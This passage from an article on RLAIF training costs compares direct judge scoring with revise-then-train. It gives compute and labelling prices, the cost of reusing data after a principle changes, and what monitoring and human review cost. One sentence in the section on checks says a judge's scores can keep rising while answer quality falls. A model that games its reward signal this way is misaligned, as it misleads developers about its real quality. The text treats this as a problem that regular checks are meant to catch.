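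A smaller judge can eliminate much of that compute. *DecomposeRL* (2026), which trains a model to check factual claims, replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight trained models of 400 million parameters each. Total compute fell from 240 to 48 GPU-hours, and average accuracy on the main tests fell from 86.3 to 85.8. Training the small judges took another 24 GPU-hours, so even the first run used less compute overall.

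*Our Own Jev* (2026) found a similar gap between judges that produce a verdict in one pass. A 4-billion-parameter judge used 0.049 GPU-hours per 1,000 sessions, and a 27-billion-parameter one used 0.50. A judge called through a provider's API cost about $6.30 for the same number of sessions. For 935,000 such verdicts, the smaller judge would use about 46 GPU-hours, the larger one would use about 470, and the API judge would cost about $5,900.

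### Labels for a reward model

Direct RLAIF avoids the cost of training a reward model, but each score may cost more. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, finds that judges which write out their verdicts usually cost much more to run than reward models that output a number. Direct RLAIF incurs that cost for every answer it scores during reinforcement learning. In reward-model RLAIF, the judge only labels the training pairs, and Lee and colleagues point out that this makes a very large judge more affordable.

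"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimated, at 2023 prices, that an AI preference label cost $0.06 and a human one $0.67. The AI figure is for GPT-4 labelling each pair of summaries twice, once in each order, reading 830 tokens and writing 61 each time. The human figure is based on 304 words at Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words, and excludes annotator training and any premium for experts. Labelling the 92,000 pairs in the paper's summarisation dataset would cost about $5,500 with AI and $62,000 with humans.

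The estimate is sometimes useful as history, but it is out of date. With the same token counts, a label from Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $0.009, and one from Claude Haiku 5.5 about $0.0002. The estimate also covers choices between two answers for training a reward model, so it doesn't directly measure the cost of scoring answers during reinforcement learning.

### Reusing data and changing a principle

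A direct RLAIF score remains a valid judgement of an old answer, but it is no longer useful for on-policy training once the policy stops producing answers like that. A developer who changes a training setting and starts again must therefore generate and score new answers. The old answers and scores can still serve other purposes, such as choosing examples for SFT.

Revisions are easier to reuse. Bai and colleagues trained separate models on the first one, two, three or all four revisions, without writing new data for each. Reuse matters because developers rarely get the settings right the first time. *It's Just a Small Weapon* chose its learning rates by comparing three values. At the Qwen3-8B prices, three full runs of direct RLAIF would cost about $1,790. Revise-then-train would cost $834 for the first run and $265 for each of the other two, which would reuse the revisions. The total would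 be about $1,360, so revise-then-train becomes the cheaper method.

With both methods, changing a principle is cheaper than collecting new human labels, which was one of Bai and colleagues' reasons for developing Constitutional AI. In direct RLAIF, the developer edits the judge's prompt and trains again. The edit takes minutes, but a full rerun costs another $598, because the new principle could change any of the scores.

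In revise-then-train, the developer has to replace only the revisions that the old principle influenced. Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 principles in each round, so the chance that a given principle affected a prompt was

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^4 \approx 23\%.$$

That is about 42,000 prompts. Rewriting their critiques and revisions would cost at most $105, and another SFT run would bring the total to about $370. The developer can limit the rewriting to these prompts only if they recorded which principle produced each revision. If every revision had used the whole constitution, the developer would have to replace them all.

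Other supervised data can cost more to replace. For each version of its constitution, *It's Just a Small Weapon* trained on 25 million tokens of synthetic documents that a large Claude model wrote. Generating these documents at the price of Claude Opus 5.5 would cost $500, not counting the prompts and any rejected documents.

*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* avoids retraining by teaching the model to apply whatever principles appear in its prompt, but each answer costs more to generate because the model also writes a draft and a reflection on it. If these add 900 tokens per answer, the extra cost is about $0.00054 per answer at the Qwen3-8B price, and would equal the cost of one $598 training run after about 1.1 million answers. A developer who changes principles often, or has few users, might still prefer this method.

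### Engineers, checks and reviewers

Reinforcement learning is harder to run than revise-then-train, which can finish each step before starting the next. In reinforcement learning, sampling, judging and training depend on one another, so a slow judge keeps the other machines waiting. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, found that waiting for judgements took up most of the training time not spent on the agent's own actions or the computer environment. To shorten the wait, it starts judging before the agent has finished the task. The estimates above don't include the time engineers spend building and maintaining such a system.

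*Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the time for each stage of training an 8-billion-parameter judge on eight GPUs. SFT took 2.5 hours, selecting good answers took 3.5 hours, and reinforcement learning took 23 hours. The whole run cost about $690. The stages did different work, so these times don't show how much longer reinforcement learning would take than SFT to produce the same improvement.

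Direct RLAIF also needs regular checks, because the judge's scores can keep rising after quality starts to fall. Ye and Benton typically checked every 50 steps, collecting 100 assessments from their strong judge each time. In their experiments with prompted judges, they used most of the strong judge's assessments for these checks and for choosing between versions of the weak judge.

Lee and colleagues' run had about 7,300 updates, so checking it as often would take about 14,600 assessments. These would cost about $380 if Claude Opus 5.5 read 1,500 tokens and wrote 1,000 for each. A person spending ten minutes on each would need more than 2,400 hours. Checking less often would save money and time but could miss the best checkpoint.

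The main human cost of revise-then-train is reviewing the data. Having people read all 731,324 revisions once would cost about $80,000 at Google Cloud's 2023 rate, even if each revision had only 50 words. That is almost a hundred times the compute cost of the whole method. Reviewing a random sample is more practical. If 5% of revisions are faulty, an estimate of that share from a sample of 1,000 would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, but the sample could easily miss a rare and serious fault.

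*Thomson* (2026) concentrates expert time on a smaller set of answers. Experts followed a written constitution, editing answers that needed minor changes and rewriting those with larger problems. To get more data, the project had three open models rewrite other answers, and a judge removed revisions that were outdated or evasive. The project used the results as preference pairs for DPO rather than for plain SFT. Expert revisions cost much more than generated ones, but the developer can reuse them with a later model.
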